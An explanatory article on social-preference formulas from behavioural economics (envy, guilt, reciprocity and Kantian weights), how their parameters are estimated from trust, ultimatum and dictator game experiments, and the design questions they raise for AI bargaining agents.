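# Building social preferences measured in behavioural economics experiments into AI systems

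## What social preferences are and why some want to put them into AI

A social preference is a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff because of what other people receive or how they behave. Behavioural economists have measured such preferences since about 1980, mostly by having volunteers play short games for real money. They summarise the players' choices in formulas with a few estimated numbers, such as one for how much a person minds having less than the other player. Some researchers now propose building these formulas into AI systems that bargain, set prices or divide money on someone's behalf.

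Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, ran a small market of this kind among its own staff in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then haggled for them without coming back for approval, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", while another wanted his agent to negotiate hard and open low. Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of the aggressive instructions on prices after accounting for the sellers' original asking prices. The choice of model did affect prices. In parallel runs of the market, the same seller sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 when a larger model did the selling and for $38 when a smaller one did.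 The $27 gap probably reflects bargaining skill more than kindness, but one colleague still gains it at the other's expense.

Suppose the seller would sell the bike for anything above $30, the buyer would pay up to $70, and the selling agent knows both figures. Any price in between leaves both people better off, so the agent has to choose which to aim for. An agent that counts only the seller's gain pushes towards $70. At $50 each side gains $20. Moving to $70 brings the seller another $20 but opens a $40 gap between their gains. A designer who wants the agent to stop at $50 therefore has to make it count each dollar of that gap as a loss of more than 50 cents. Someone has to choose that number or leave it to whatever the model picked up in training. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) studies the same situation in consumer markets, with one language-model agent buying and another selling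 real products.

### Four games

Most of the evidence on how people weigh such things comes from a handful of games between strangers.

In the **dictator game**, one player gets a sum of money, such as $10, and decides how much to pass to a second player, who has no say. A purely selfish player, whom economists call *homo economicus*, keeps all of it. Engel's *Dictator games* (2011) pooled some 25 years of these experiments and found that dictators gave away 28.3% on average, and that 36% of them gave nothing. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked the analysis and confirmed it with one important exception. They found that letting dictators take money from the other player as well as give it had a sizeable effect, whereas Engel had found no significant effect. Some of what looks like generosity may therefore depend on which options the experimenter offers.

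In the **ultimatum game**, one player proposes a division of the $10, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. A selfish responder accepts $1 because it is more than nothing, and a selfish proposer who expects this offers no more. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders tend to reject offers below a fifth of the sum, so a proposer who offers $4 may be generous or may only want to avoid rejection. Average offers are lower in the dictator game, where nobody can reject anything, which suggests that the wish to avoid rejection explains a good part of what proposers offer.

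In the **trust game**, a first player can hand over money, which grows on the way, and a second player decides how much to return. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) covers 162 replications of the original version, with more than 23,000 participants. *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2021) uses a simpler version in which each player has only two choices. It was played by 136 people in a laboratory at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, for points worth 17 euro cents each. In one of the games, both players end with 30 points if the first player keeps her money. If she hands it over, the second player can share the proceeds, leaving both with 60 points, or keep them, leaving him with 90 and her with 10. A selfish second player keeps the proceeds. A selfish first player expects this and keeps her money, so both end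 with 30 points when they could have had 60. Every participant decided for both roles, and 35% handed the money over while 25% shared.

In the **sequential prisoner's dilemma**, two players choose in turn whether to cooperate or defect. In one of the Tilburg versions, they earn 65 points each if both cooperate and 25 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 90 and the cooperator 10. Whatever the first player has done, the second earns more by defecting (90 against 65, or 25 against 10), so two selfish players both defect. As first player, 29% of participants cooperated. As second player, 31% cooperated if the first player had cooperated, and only 3% did so after a defection.

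Most people in these last two games did what a selfish player would do. The social preferences that economists measure there come from a large minority, so an average over everyone hides the difference between the two groups.

### Trust is partly a belief

The two players in the trust game face different problems, and it is easy to confuse trust with reciprocity. In the Tilburg game, the first player gets 30 points for certain if she holds on to the money. If she hands it over, she gets 60 if the other player shares and 10 if he keeps it, so she can expect to gain only if she thinks the chance of sharing is above 40%. Van Leeuwen and Alger also asked participants what they thought others would do, and the average guess was 24%, close to the true 25%. Handing the money over therefore earned about 22 points on average, less than the 30 from holding on, yet a third of participants did it. Some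 presumably expected more sharing than the average participant did, and some may have liked the gamble. Others may have cared about the other player, since handing over raises the pair's total from 60 points to at least 100. Trust in this sense is a belief about others combined with a willingness to risk being wrong, so a person with no social preferences can still be very trusting.

The second player already has the money and knows that sharing will cost him 30 points. If he shares because she was kind to him, that is reciprocity, which means rewarding a kind act, or punishing an unkind one, at a cost to oneself. But he might also share because he dislikes a split of 90 to 10, however it came about. Researchers can check by giving a second player the same money without any first player having chosen to trust him, and seeing whether he shares less. *How to identify trust and reciprocity*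 (Cox, 2004) is the classic attempt to separate these motives. Drucker and colleagues repeated the study in 2026 and reproduced one finding but not a second, so the separation is less settled than textbook accounts of the game may suggest.

The distinction affects where a number would go in an AI system. A preference for repaying kindness can be part of the system's objective. An expectation about how often others repay belongs in its model of the people or programs it deals with, and should change when they do. An agent that copied the 35% of participants who handed over their money would act on the beliefs and risk-taking of Tilburg volunteers in a market where the other side may be a company's pricing software.

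### What an objective is

An AI system's objective is what its training pushes it towards, and this objective takes a different form in each of the two kinds of system discussed here.

In **reinforcement learning**, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward over time. A designer can write a social preference into that reward. For the bike seller, the reward could be the owner's gain in dollars, minus 0.6 for every dollar by which that gain exceeds the buyer's. Above $50, each extra dollar on the price adds 1 to the owner's gain but widens the gap by 2, which takes 1.2 off the reward, so an agent that has learned to maximise its reward will stop at $50. Anyone with access to the code can see the 0.6 and dispute it.

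A **language model**, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, has no such line. It first learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it, and its developers then train it further. In one common method, people judge the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which outputs they prefer, and developers use its scores to train the first. The finished model reflects those people's preferences to some extent, though nobody wrote them down as weights. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu criticise how little of this process outsiders can see. They add that even when a company publishes its guiding principles, readers cannot tell from them how the finished system will trade those principles off against money.

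One way to apply the economists' formulas to AI is **fine-tuning**, which means training a finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) start from a formula for a certain type of player and calculate what that player would do in a game with given payoffs. They turn each answer and the reasoning behind it into a training example, then train GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a few hundred of these. The number in the formula shapes the examples, but it can't be read directly from the trained model. To learn what weight the model has ended up with, the researchers have to let it play and estimate the weight from its choices, much as they would with a person.

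The whole path from experiment to AI system has roughly these steps:

1. Choose a formula that turns the payoffs, and perhaps the other player's conduct, into one score.
2. Estimate the numbers in it from people's choices in games.
3. Correct the estimates for who took part, if they are to stand for a wider public.
4. Decide which of the measured preferences the AI system should have.
5. Build them in, through a reward or through training examples.
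6. Test whether the system acts on them, including in situations that its training did not cover.

Chen and colleagues propose a similar sequence that ends in official certification of the finished system. However, their sequence starts with the AI model playing the games and uses existing estimates of human preferences as the benchmark. They leave the choice among preferences to bodies such as an AI safety board.

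### The case for transfer, and two doubts

Supporters like the idea first because its numbers are explicit. An instruction to be fair doesn't specify how much of the owner's money the AI may give up for fairness, and two people who both approve of it may have very different amounts in mind. A weight of 0.6 on the gap specifies the amount, and a critic can say that it should be 0.3.

Decades of experiments with people also provide a baseline for comparing models. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o play van Leeuwen and Alger's games, and in the trust game described above it chose to share in 98% of sessions, compared with 25% for people. Two other OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, hardly ever cooperated, except that they accepted the offers made to them in the ultimatum game. These are older models, and newer ones may behave differently. But the differences between them are a problem for anyone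 who would rather not choose a number for an agent's social preferences, because a firm that replaced GPT-4o with either of the other two would have turned a very generous agent into a selfish one without deciding to.

The strongest argument, if it holds, is that a formula for social preferences could predict choices in new situations. Van Leeuwen and Alger ran the trust game with three different payoffs for sharing and left the other payoffs as they were. When sharing left each player with 50 points, which meant the second player gave up 40, 18% shared. When the second player gave up 30 points, 25% shared, and at 20 points, 40% did. A rule such as "share a quarter of the time" fits only the middle case. A formula that weighs the points given up against the reduction in inequality can in principle fit all three, then forecast the result for a fourth payoff that nobody has tested. GPT-4o shared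 in 88%, 98% and 98% of sessions, so the size of the sacrifice made little difference to its choices. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that a formula can summarise almost any set of choices, and that it is useful only when it predicts behaviour outside the games used to fit it.

The first of two doubts about this is that the people measured may be a poor guide to what the public would do, let alone the customers of a particular firm. The Tilburg estimates come from 136 volunteers at a university laboratory, and the makeup of such groups affects the results. Johnson and Mislin report in *Trust games* that students in the second role send back less than other people do.

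The other doubt would remain even with perfect data, because what people do is not always what they want done for them. Van Leeuwen and Alger could fit their formula sensibly to 109 of their participants, most of whom slightly liked being ahead of the other player. Few designers would want to copy that. Also, a participant who shares in the trust game gives up her own points, whereas an agent that lets the bike go for $50 gives up its owner's money, and the owner may have told it to negotiate hard.

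## Choosing a formula for the preference

Economists call the score that a formula gives to an outcome its **utility**, and they assume that a player picks the option with the highest utility. For *homo economicus*, utility is simply the player's own payoff. The smallest change that makes room for other people is to add a fixed fraction of what the other player gets:

utility = own payoff + a × other's payoff

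If a is 0.4, a player will give up a dollar whenever the other gains more than $2.50 from it. If a is negative, the player is spiteful and will pay to make the other poorer, which could explain why responders in the ultimatum game reject low offers. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, describe how this formula failed. Responders' rejections can be used to estimate how spiteful they are. Since proposers come from the same population, the formula then predicts how much they should offer, and its predictions are well above their actual offers.

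### Weighing the gap

In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula in which a player cares about the gap between the two payoffs, and may mind it more from one side than from the other:

utility = own payoff − α × (amount by which own falls short of other's) − β × (amount by which own exceeds other's)

At most one of the two amounts is above zero. The weight α represents envy and β represents guilt. Economists call the combination **inequity aversion**. With more than two players, the formula averages the gaps over all the other players.

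Envy explains why responders reject low offers. A responder who accepts $2 out of $10 ends up $6 behind, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α to him and rejecting is worth 0. He rejects if his α is above one third. Dictators give because of guilt. Each dollar a dictator passes on costs her 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so she gives until the split is even if her β is above 0.5, and gives nothing if it is below. Capraro and colleagues report that donations in real dictator games cluster at zero and at half, but the formula does not predict that some people give a fifth.

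Fehr and Schmidt assumed that guilt is never larger than envy and that β, the weight on guilt, lies between 0 and 1. A player with a β above 1 would throw away his own money to reduce his lead. They ruled out negative values, which would mean that a player enjoys being ahead, for simplicity, although they believed that such people exist.

### How much guilt it takes to return the money

Say that keeping the proceeds of a trust game pays the second player T and leaves the first with S, while returning part of them pays both players R. If he returns money there is no gap, and his utility is R. If he keeps it, he is ahead by T − S, and his utility is T − β(T − S). He therefore returns money when

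R ≥ T − β(T − S), which is the same as β ≥ (T − R) / (T − S)

The top of the fraction is the number of points he gives up, and the bottom is the gap he removes. With T = 90, R = 70 and S = 10, he gives up 20 points to remove a gap of 80, so a β of 0.25 is enough. With T = 80, R = 50 and S = 20, he gives up 30 points to remove a gap of 60, so he needs a β of 0.50. Envy doesn't affect the result because he is never behind.

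The Tilburg participants played six such games, and van Leeuwen and Alger report how many returned money in each:

| T (keeps) | S (left to the other) | R (each, if he returns) | β needed | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 70 | 0.17 | 51% |
| 90 | 10 | 70 | 0.25 | 40% |
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 0.33 | 35% |
| 90 | 10 | 60 | 0.38 | 25% |
| 80 | 20 | 50 | 0.50 | 27% |
| 90 | 10 | 50 | 0.50 | 18% |

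The shares fall as the required guilt rises, as we would expect if people differ in their β. The last two rows have the same threshold, so under this formula the same people should return money in both, yet 27% did in one and 18% in the other. Returning costs 40 points in the last game and 30 in the one above it. People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and economists allow for such errors when they estimate the weights. Or people may react to the size of the sacrifice itself, which this formula can't express.

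A designer can read the table in reverse, starting from a value of β to find what an agent will do in each game. An agent with a β of 0.3 returns money in the first two games and keeps it in the other four.

### Weighing the total and the worst-off

Suppose an agent's owner would get $40 from either of two contracts, while the other side would get $40 from the first and $75 from the second. If α, the weight on envy, is above zero, the agent will refuse the second contract, even though accepting it would cost the owner nothing. Experiments in the early 2000s found that some people do the opposite and accept a wider gap in payoffs if it raises the combined total.

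Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's formula of 2002 allows for both kinds of people. It gives the other player's payoff a weight of ρ when one is ahead and σ when one is behind:

utility when ahead = (1 − ρ) × own payoff + ρ × other's payoff

utility when behind = (1 − σ) × own payoff + σ × other's payoff

Setting ρ = β and σ = −α gives back Fehr and Schmidt's formula. But σ can also be positive, which describes a person who is behind and still glad when the other gains. Both lines can then be rewritten as one:

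utility = (1 − ρ − σ) × own payoff + σ × total of both payoffs + (ρ − σ) × the lower payoff

So σ is the weight on the total, and ρ − σ is the weight on whoever is worse off. With ρ = 0.4 and σ = 0.1, the $75 contract scores 43.5 and the equal one scores 40, so the agent signs the $75 contract.

Charness and Rabin tested the variants on a series of dictator games. According to Capraro and colleagues, selfishness was consistent with 68% of the choices, inequity aversion with 75%, and positive weights on both payoffs with 97%. The last figure is higher partly because that category also covers most of the selfish choices, since a player who puts a tiny positive weight on the other's payoff is nearly selfish. But Engelmann and Strobel compared the formulas directly in 2004 and also found that concern for the total payoff and for the worst-off player predicted choices better than inequity aversion.

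A positive σ alone cannot explain why responders reject low offers in the ultimatum game. A responder who values the proposer's gain would accept $1 out of $10, because both players would otherwise get nothing. To explain rejections without envy, the formula has to account for the responder's anger in another way, as Charness and Rabin's full version does with a reciprocity term.

### Kindness, and beliefs about beliefs

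Bicchieri and Chavez (2010) found that responders reject the same offer at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. None of the formulas above can produce this difference, because they depend only on final payoffs, which are the same in each case. In a later survey of the field, Fehr and Schmidt (2006) themselves include a section on whether people who punish want revenge or a smaller gap in payoffs.

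Rabin had published a formula for intentions in 1993, for games in which both players choose at once. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger extended the idea in 2004 to games with turns:

utility = own payoff + Y × (my kindness to you) × (your kindness to me, as I see it)

Kindness here is the payoff one player means to give the other, minus the midpoint between the most and the least she could have given. Unkind acts have negative kindness. The formula multiplies the two players' kindness, and two negatives make a positive, so answering an unkind act with another raises utility, just as returning a favour does. Y is how much the player cares about reciprocating.

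In the trust game with T = 90, R = 60 and S = 10, both players end with 30 points if the first player holds on to her money. If she hands it over, the second player can return some, which leaves her with 60 points, or keep everything, which leaves her with 10. The midpoint is 35, so his kindness is +25 if he returns money and −25 if he keeps it all. Her kindness depends on what she expected him to do. If she expected him to keep everything, she meant to give him 90 points rather than 30, and her kindness is +30 because the midpoint is 60. If she expected him to return money, she meant to give him only 60, and her kindness is +15 because the midpoint is 45.

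By returning the money, he gives up 30 points and raises his kindness by 50. He prefers to return it if Y × 50 × her kindness is at least 30. This requires a Y of at least 0.02 if he thinks she expected nothing back, and at least 0.04 if he thinks she was counting on it. The formula therefore makes no simple prediction for a player with a Y of 0.03, who keeps the money if she is sure he will return it and returns it if she is sure he will keep it. His behaviour matches her expectation only if he returns the money two times out of three and she expects him to do so.

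To use this formula, a researcher has to know what the second player thinks the first player expected. Van Leeuwen and Alger could pay participants for accurate guesses about what others would do, because they could check the guesses against real choices. To check a guess about someone's expectations, the researcher has to ask about those expectations too, and the errors in both answers add up. An AI agent would face the same problem in every deal. If the other side is a pricing program, it isn't clear what would count as its expectation.

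The other reciprocity models are no easier to program. Rabin's model measures kindness as a fraction of the possible range, so kindness has the same weight whether $10 or $10,000 is at stake, and monetary payoffs outweigh it as the sums grow. Falk and Fischbacher's 2006 model combines intentions with the gap in payoffs and gives less weight to harm that the other player could not avoid, so its user has to judge which acts were deliberate.

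In the second part of their analysis, van Leeuwen and Alger use a simpler rule, borrowed from Charness and Rabin, that depends only on payoffs. A first move counts as nice if the outcome with the highest joint payoff can still be reached afterwards, and as misbehaviour if it can't. After a nice move the second player's guilt becomes β + γ, and after misbehaviour his envy becomes α + δ. In the trust game he then returns money when β + γ, rather than β alone, reaches the threshold. The rule takes only a few lines of code, but it classifies a move the same way whatever the first player knew or expected.

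When van Leeuwen and Alger added these two numbers, their estimates of envy and guilt changed. Some of the behaviour attributed to guilt under the simpler formula may therefore be people repaying kindness. If so, an agent given that formula's β would show everyone some of the generosity that people reserve for those who have treated them well.

### What if everyone did the same?

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull's *homo moralis* (2013) has a different kind of motive. This player asks what she would earn if the other player acted exactly as she does:

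utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff, given what the other does + κ × own payoff if the other did the same as I do

With κ = 0 the player is *homo economicus*, and with κ = 1 the player does what would be best if everyone did it. Alger and Weibull proved that evolution favours a κ that matches how strongly people tend to meet others with the same preference. If people meet at random, the favoured κ is zero.

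In one prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at once. Each gets 65 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator 10. Against a cooperator, a player with a κ of 0.4 scores 65 for cooperating and 64 for defecting (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 25). Against a defector, she scores 32 for cooperating and 25 for defecting, so she cooperates either way. If her κ is 0.3, she does the reverse of reciprocating. She defects against a cooperator, where defecting gains her 25 points, and cooperates with a defector, where it would gain her only 15.

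"Doing the same" makes no sense in a game with two different roles, so van Leeuwen and Alger told participants that they were equally likely to get either. A player can then imagine everyone following the same plan for both roles. In the trust game with T = 90, R = 70 and S = 10, if everyone plans to hand over in the first role and return in the second, a player earns 70 in either role. If everyone plans to hand over and keep, a player earns 10 in the first role and 90 in the second. Returning therefore adds 40 points across the two roles. Once κ is above one third, this outweighs the 20 points the player gives up by returning. With T = 80, R = 50 and S = 20, both plans add up to 100. Returning only moves points from one role to the other, so no κ below 1 gives a player reason to do it.

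The same arithmetic applies whenever players divide a fixed sum. In the Tilburg ultimatum games, unequal splits such as 80 and 20 add up to the same 100 points as an even split. Lu and colleagues note that a Kantian player makes the unequal offer as proposer and accepts any offer as responder. People may expect a preference called "moral" to be closer to fairness.

A Kantian player can also be easy to exploit. Suppose holding on to the money would leave each player of the 90/70/10 game with 30 points. With a κ above one third and no envy, the first player hands her money over even if she is certain the other will keep it, and ends with 10 points instead of 30. She does this because she values the 70 points each would get if the other followed her plan.

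### The combined formula

Van Leeuwen and Alger's main formula puts envy, guilt and the Kantian weight together:

utility = (1 − κ) × expected own payoff + κ × expected own payoff if both followed my plan − α × expected shortfall − β × expected lead

"Expected" means averaged over every way the game could go, weighted by how likely the player thinks each one is. Lu and colleagues give an example from the sequential prisoner's dilemma. A player plans to cooperate when moving first and believes that 10% of others would respond by defecting. She moves first half the time, so the outcome in which she cooperates first and the other player defects has a probability of 0.05. The κ term is calculated as if the other player followed the same plan as she does. If her plan is to answer cooperation with cooperation, that outcome has a probability of zero in the κ term.

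Most of the earlier formulas are special cases of this one:

| Setting | Player it describes |
|---|---|
| α = β = κ = 0 | *homo economicus* |
| α ≥ β > 0, κ = 0 | Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-averse player |
| α = −β, with β between 0 and ½, κ = 0 | an altruist, who weighs the other's payoff by β and her own by 1 − β |
| α = β = 0, κ > 0 | *homo moralis* |

A player with more of one motive can need less of another to make the same choice. For a player who hands over money herself and expects others to do the same, a Kantian weight κ of 0.1 lowers the guilt needed for her to return money from 0.25 to 0.175 in the 90/70/10 game, and from 0.50 to 0.45 in the 80/50/20 game. With a high enough κ, even someone who enjoys being ahead returns the money. A researcher who leaves κ out of the formula will mistake Kantian behaviour for extra guilt.

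Dictator games can't distinguish altruists from Kantians. Van Leeuwen and Alger show that when the experimenter multiplies each gift by some factor, an altruist and a Kantian with suitable weights give in exactly the same cases. The two types behave differently only when players respond to each other. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, an inequity-averse first player typically defects because she fears ending up behind, while a Kantian typically cooperates. A designer who set an agent's weights from dictator games alone would not know whether she had built an altruist or a Kantian.

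### The words around the payoffs

All the formulas so far predict the same choice in any two situations with the same payoffs, beliefs and moves. Capraro, Halpern and Perc argue that people don't behave that way. Responders in one ultimatum experiment were more likely to turn down an offer when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". In another game, participants chose between an equal division and an unequal one with a higher total. More of them picked the higher total when the experimenters labelled it "more generous", and more picked the equal division when the label was "more fair".

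Some of the evidence concerns the meaning of an act rather than its label. In John List's 2007 dictator game, dictators had $10 and recipients $5, and about 70% of dictators gave something. When List also let dictators take a dollar from the recipient, the most common choice was to give nothing, and only 20% took the dollar. Giving nothing had the same payoffs as before, but it was no longer the meanest option. People also dislike lying. In Gneezy's 2005 study, many participants would not send a false message that would have earned them money, and people chose differently between the same two payoffs when no lie was involved.

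Capraro and colleagues conclude that no function of money alone will do, whatever rule people use to maximise it. One remedy is to add a term for norms. Krupka and Weber's formula of 2013 is

utility = value of own payoff + w × N(action)

where N is how socially appropriate people consider the action and w is how much the player cares. They measured N by asking participants to rate each action and rewarding those who guessed the most common rating. Capraro and Perc later replaced N with the player's own view of what is right, because the two can differ. A vegan may know that most people approve of ordering steak and still refuse to.

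Capraro, Halpern and Perc propose **language-based preferences**, in which people assign utility to descriptions of what happens. A description can mention payoffs, promises, lies, or what the other player expected. This approach includes norms and reciprocity as special cases. It also explains why a price of $4.00 feels further from $3.99 than $3.99 does from $3.98, if people think in categories such as "under $4".

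The evidence against money-only formulas is strong, although some individual findings are uncertain. Several teams, for example, failed to confirm that dictators are more generous when the instructions describe the choice as taking. The proposed replacement is much less developed. If any description can have any utility, the theory can fit every result after the fact, so it needs an independent way to find those utilities. Capraro and colleagues suggest using methods from sentiment analysis, in which software scores how positive or negative a text is. They acknowledge that their games may have no equilibrium, meaning no set of choices and correct beliefs that every player is content with. Nobody has yet extended the theory to games played in turns, such as the trust game.

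For an AI system, the kind of wording effect matters. An agent that treats a lie as worse than silence is probably better than one that counts only money. But if an agent concedes more whenever the buyer calls the haggling a "community exchange", buyers can use that phrase to get a better deal at its owner's expense.

### What each choice costs a designer

Inequity aversion is the easiest formula to check because it has two numbers, each with a plain meaning. But the agent has to know what the other side gains. The bike seller's agent can stop at $50 only if it knows that the buyer would have paid $70, and the buyer has an incentive to claim less. With several bidders, someone must also decide whose gains to compare with the seller's. That question doesn't arise in a two-player laboratory game, but Fehr and Schmidt's survey has a section on it.

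If the designer drops envy and puts weight on the total, the agent will no longer block deals that cost its owner nothing. It will also accept almost any offer, and other agents may learn this quickly. Reciprocity would help it resist low offers, but each act of punishment costs the owner money, and an agent that mistakes an honest error for an insult will punish the wrong people. The payoff rule with γ and δ is easy to audit but sometimes misjudges motives. The full models might judge motives correctly if someone could supply the beliefs they require.

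A designer who uses the Kantian weight doesn't have to compare the owner's gain with the buyer's, but she does have to define "everyone" in the question "What if everyone did this?" If a seller's agent chooses the price that would be best for sellers if they all charged it, it will keep prices high. If it chooses as though it were the buyer half the time, a higher price gains it nothing on average.

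Lu and colleagues built their moral agent on *homo moralis*. With a large enough κ, such an agent has reason to return the money in the 90/70/10 game, because returning it raises the pair's total payoff. In the 80/50/20 game, returning the money makes the two payoffs equal but doesn't raise the total, so a designer who wants the agent to return it has to add guilt to the formula.

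## Estimating the parameters from people's choices

People cannot report their own β, so economists infer it from their choices. A single choice only sets a limit on β. Suppose guilt is a player's only social motive, and he returns the money in the trust game with T = 90, R = 70 and S = 10. His β is then at least 0.25, but could be 0.3 or 0.9. If he keeps the money when R falls to 60, his β is also below 0.375. Each new set of payoffs narrows the range, but estimating a formula with several weights also requires several kinds of game. Van Leeuwen and Alger contrast their experiment with one by Miettinen and colleagues (2020), who gave each participant a single sequential prisoner's dilemma. That team could compare six formulas across the whole group but had too little data to estimate any one person's weights.

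### Collecting the choices

The Tilburg participants each played 18 games in random order: six trust games, six ultimatum games and six sequential prisoner's dilemmas. Van Leeuwen and Alger used the **strategy method**, in which participants write down a full plan before play begins. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the plan covers what to do when moving first, what to do if the other player has cooperated, and what to do if the other player has defected. The researchers therefore learn how a participant would respond to defection even if no one defects against her.

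One drawback of the method is that someone who decides in advance how to respond to a defection may be calmer than someone who has just been cheated. Van Leeuwen and Alger also cite evidence from dictator games that people are less selfish when they don't know which role they will get, so they accept that their estimates may overstate social preferences.

After each plan, participants guessed how often others would make each choice. They were paid for their decisions in one game and for the accuracy of a guess in another, both drawn at random. If both payments had come from the same game, a participant could have handed over her money and insured herself by guessing that nobody would return it. The payment for accuracy fell with the square of the error, so an honest guess earned the most on average. Asking for guesses may itself change how people play. Of three earlier studies that tested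 this, one found that asking made people contribute less to a shared pot, one found that it made them contribute more, and one found no effect.

### From choices to weights

If people never made mistakes, one odd choice could rule out every possible β. Returning the money in the 80/50/20 game takes a β of at least 0.50, and keeping it in the 80/60/20 game takes a β below 0.33, so no value fits a player who does both. Economists therefore assume that people are more likely to choose a plan the higher its utility is, but sometimes choose another. The usual version of this assumption is the **logit model**:

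probability of a plan = exp(utility of that plan / λ) ÷ sum of exp(utility / λ) over all plans in the game

Here exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The **noise parameter** λ is measured in points, like the payoffs. When one of two plans is worth 10 points more than the other, a player with a λ of 2 picks the better plan 99% of the time, one with a λ of 7 picks it 81% of the time, and one with a λ of 20 picks it only 62% of the time. Players make more mistakes when the difference between the plans is smaller. If the better plan is worth only 2 points more, the player with a λ of 7 picks it 57% of the time.

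Researchers then look for the weights under which the choices they observed are most probable, a method called **maximum likelihood**. Suppose a second player in three trust games returns the money when R is 70 and keeps it when R is 60 or 50, with T = 90 and S = 10 throughout. If guilt is his only social motive and his λ is 10, the probabilities for three candidate values of β are:

| β | Returns at R = 70 | Keeps at R = 60 | Keeps at R = 50 | All three choices |
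|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 95% | 98% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 65% | 83% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 94% | 14% | 31% | 4% |

A β of 0.3 makes his choices most probable, so it is the best estimate of the three. The full estimation searches over α, β, κ and λ together. It compares whole plans rather than single moves, and uses each participant's own guesses to calculate what she expected to earn.

Van Leeuwen and Alger tested the procedure on simulated players whose weights they knew. The estimates were close to the true weights for most players when λ was 5, but were often far off when λ was 20. The median λ of the real participants was 4.5, so most people's choices were consistent enough for the method to work in principle.

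### The Tilburg estimates

Van Leeuwen and Alger first treated all the choices as if one person had made them. This average participant has an envy weight α of 0.16, a guilt weight β of 0.24, a Kantian weight κ of 0.10 and a λ of 7.19. With that λ, she is about four times as likely to choose a plan as an alternative worth 10 points less.

These figures come from 112 of the 136 participants. Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated weights for each person separately, and some of the estimates were absurd, including an envy weight of almost 90,000. They left out the 24 people who had any weight above 2 or below −2. Those people may have chosen almost at random or followed a rule the formula doesn't cover. With all 136 included, the average weights barely change, to 0.18, 0.25 and 0.11.

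Among the 112 participants, the median person has an α of 0.11, a β of 0.18 and a κ of 0.10. The guilt parameter, β, varies the most, from −1.55 to 1.08. Envy and guilt are negatively correlated, and some participants dislike being behind but enjoy being ahead.

### Two or three kinds of people

Van Leeuwen and Alger used a **finite mixture model** to describe these differences without 112 separate sets of weights. In this model, each participant belongs to one of a small number of types, and they estimated each type's weights and share of the group together. With two types, the larger makes up 62% of participants and has an α of 0.12 and a β of 0.35. The smaller makes up 38% and has an α of 0.18 and a β of zero. Both have a κ of 0.10. Nearly everyone fits clearly into one type or the other.

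The table below lists these estimates alongside the thresholds and return rates of the six trust games. The thresholds are calculated from the payoffs and assume that guilt is the player's only social preference. The observed return rates cover all 136 participants, although Lu and colleagues, who reprint them, give the number as 112. The last three columns show what a player with the estimated weights would do if she expected to be trusted and made no mistakes.

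| Game (T/R/S) | β needed | Share who returned | Average weights | Larger type (62%) | Smaller type (38%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/70/20 | 0.17 | 51% | returns | returns | keeps |
| 90/70/10 | 0.25 | 40% | returns | returns | keeps |
| 80/60/20 | 0.33 | 35% | keeps | returns | keeps |
| 90/60/10 | 0.375 | 25% | keeps | returns | keeps |
| 80/50/20 | 0.50 | 27% | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 90/50/10 | 0.50 | 18% | keeps | keeps | keeps |

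An agent with the average weights returns the money in two games, while the larger group returns it in four and the smaller group in none. This agent behaves like neither group, which is a problem for anyone deciding how to combine different people's preferences.

The average weights also predict badly. Van Leeuwen and Alger left out one game at a time, estimated the weights from the other 17, and predicted each person's full plan in the missing game. Guessing at random would be right 21% of the time, and assuming that everyone is selfish was right 49% of the time. The average α, β and κ did slightly worse, at 48%. Estimating weights for two types of people raised accuracy to 54%, and three types raised it to 56%, about the same as separate weights for each person. Adding reciprocity to the separate weights raised it to 59%, whereas adding κ to envy and guilt alone raised it by only 0.3 percentage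 points. In the left-out games, the formulas predicted better than the assumption of selfishness only when they allowed for differences between people, and by about 10 percentage points at most.

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The many Faces of Human Sociality*, also found three types in a separate experiment, none of them purely selfish. Strongly altruistic people put a large weight on the other player's payoff, even when they are behind, and reciprocate moderately. Moderately altruistic people put a smaller positive weight on it and don't repay kindness. People of the third type are selfish when ahead, but strongly dislike the other player's gains when behind. People's types predicted their choices almost as well as their individual weights did, much as in Tilburg.

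But the types don't match. Bruhin and colleagues' two altruistic types would have a negative α in van Leeuwen and Alger's formula, whereas no type in van Leeuwen and Alger's main estimates has a negative α. The two teams used different games, and Bruhin and colleagues' model had no Kantian weight. It also isn't certain that selfish people are absent. When van Leeuwen and Alger looked for the simplest adequate formula for each person, plain self-interest was the best choice for 21 of the 112, though they suggest that 18 plans per person may be too few to detect weaker motives.

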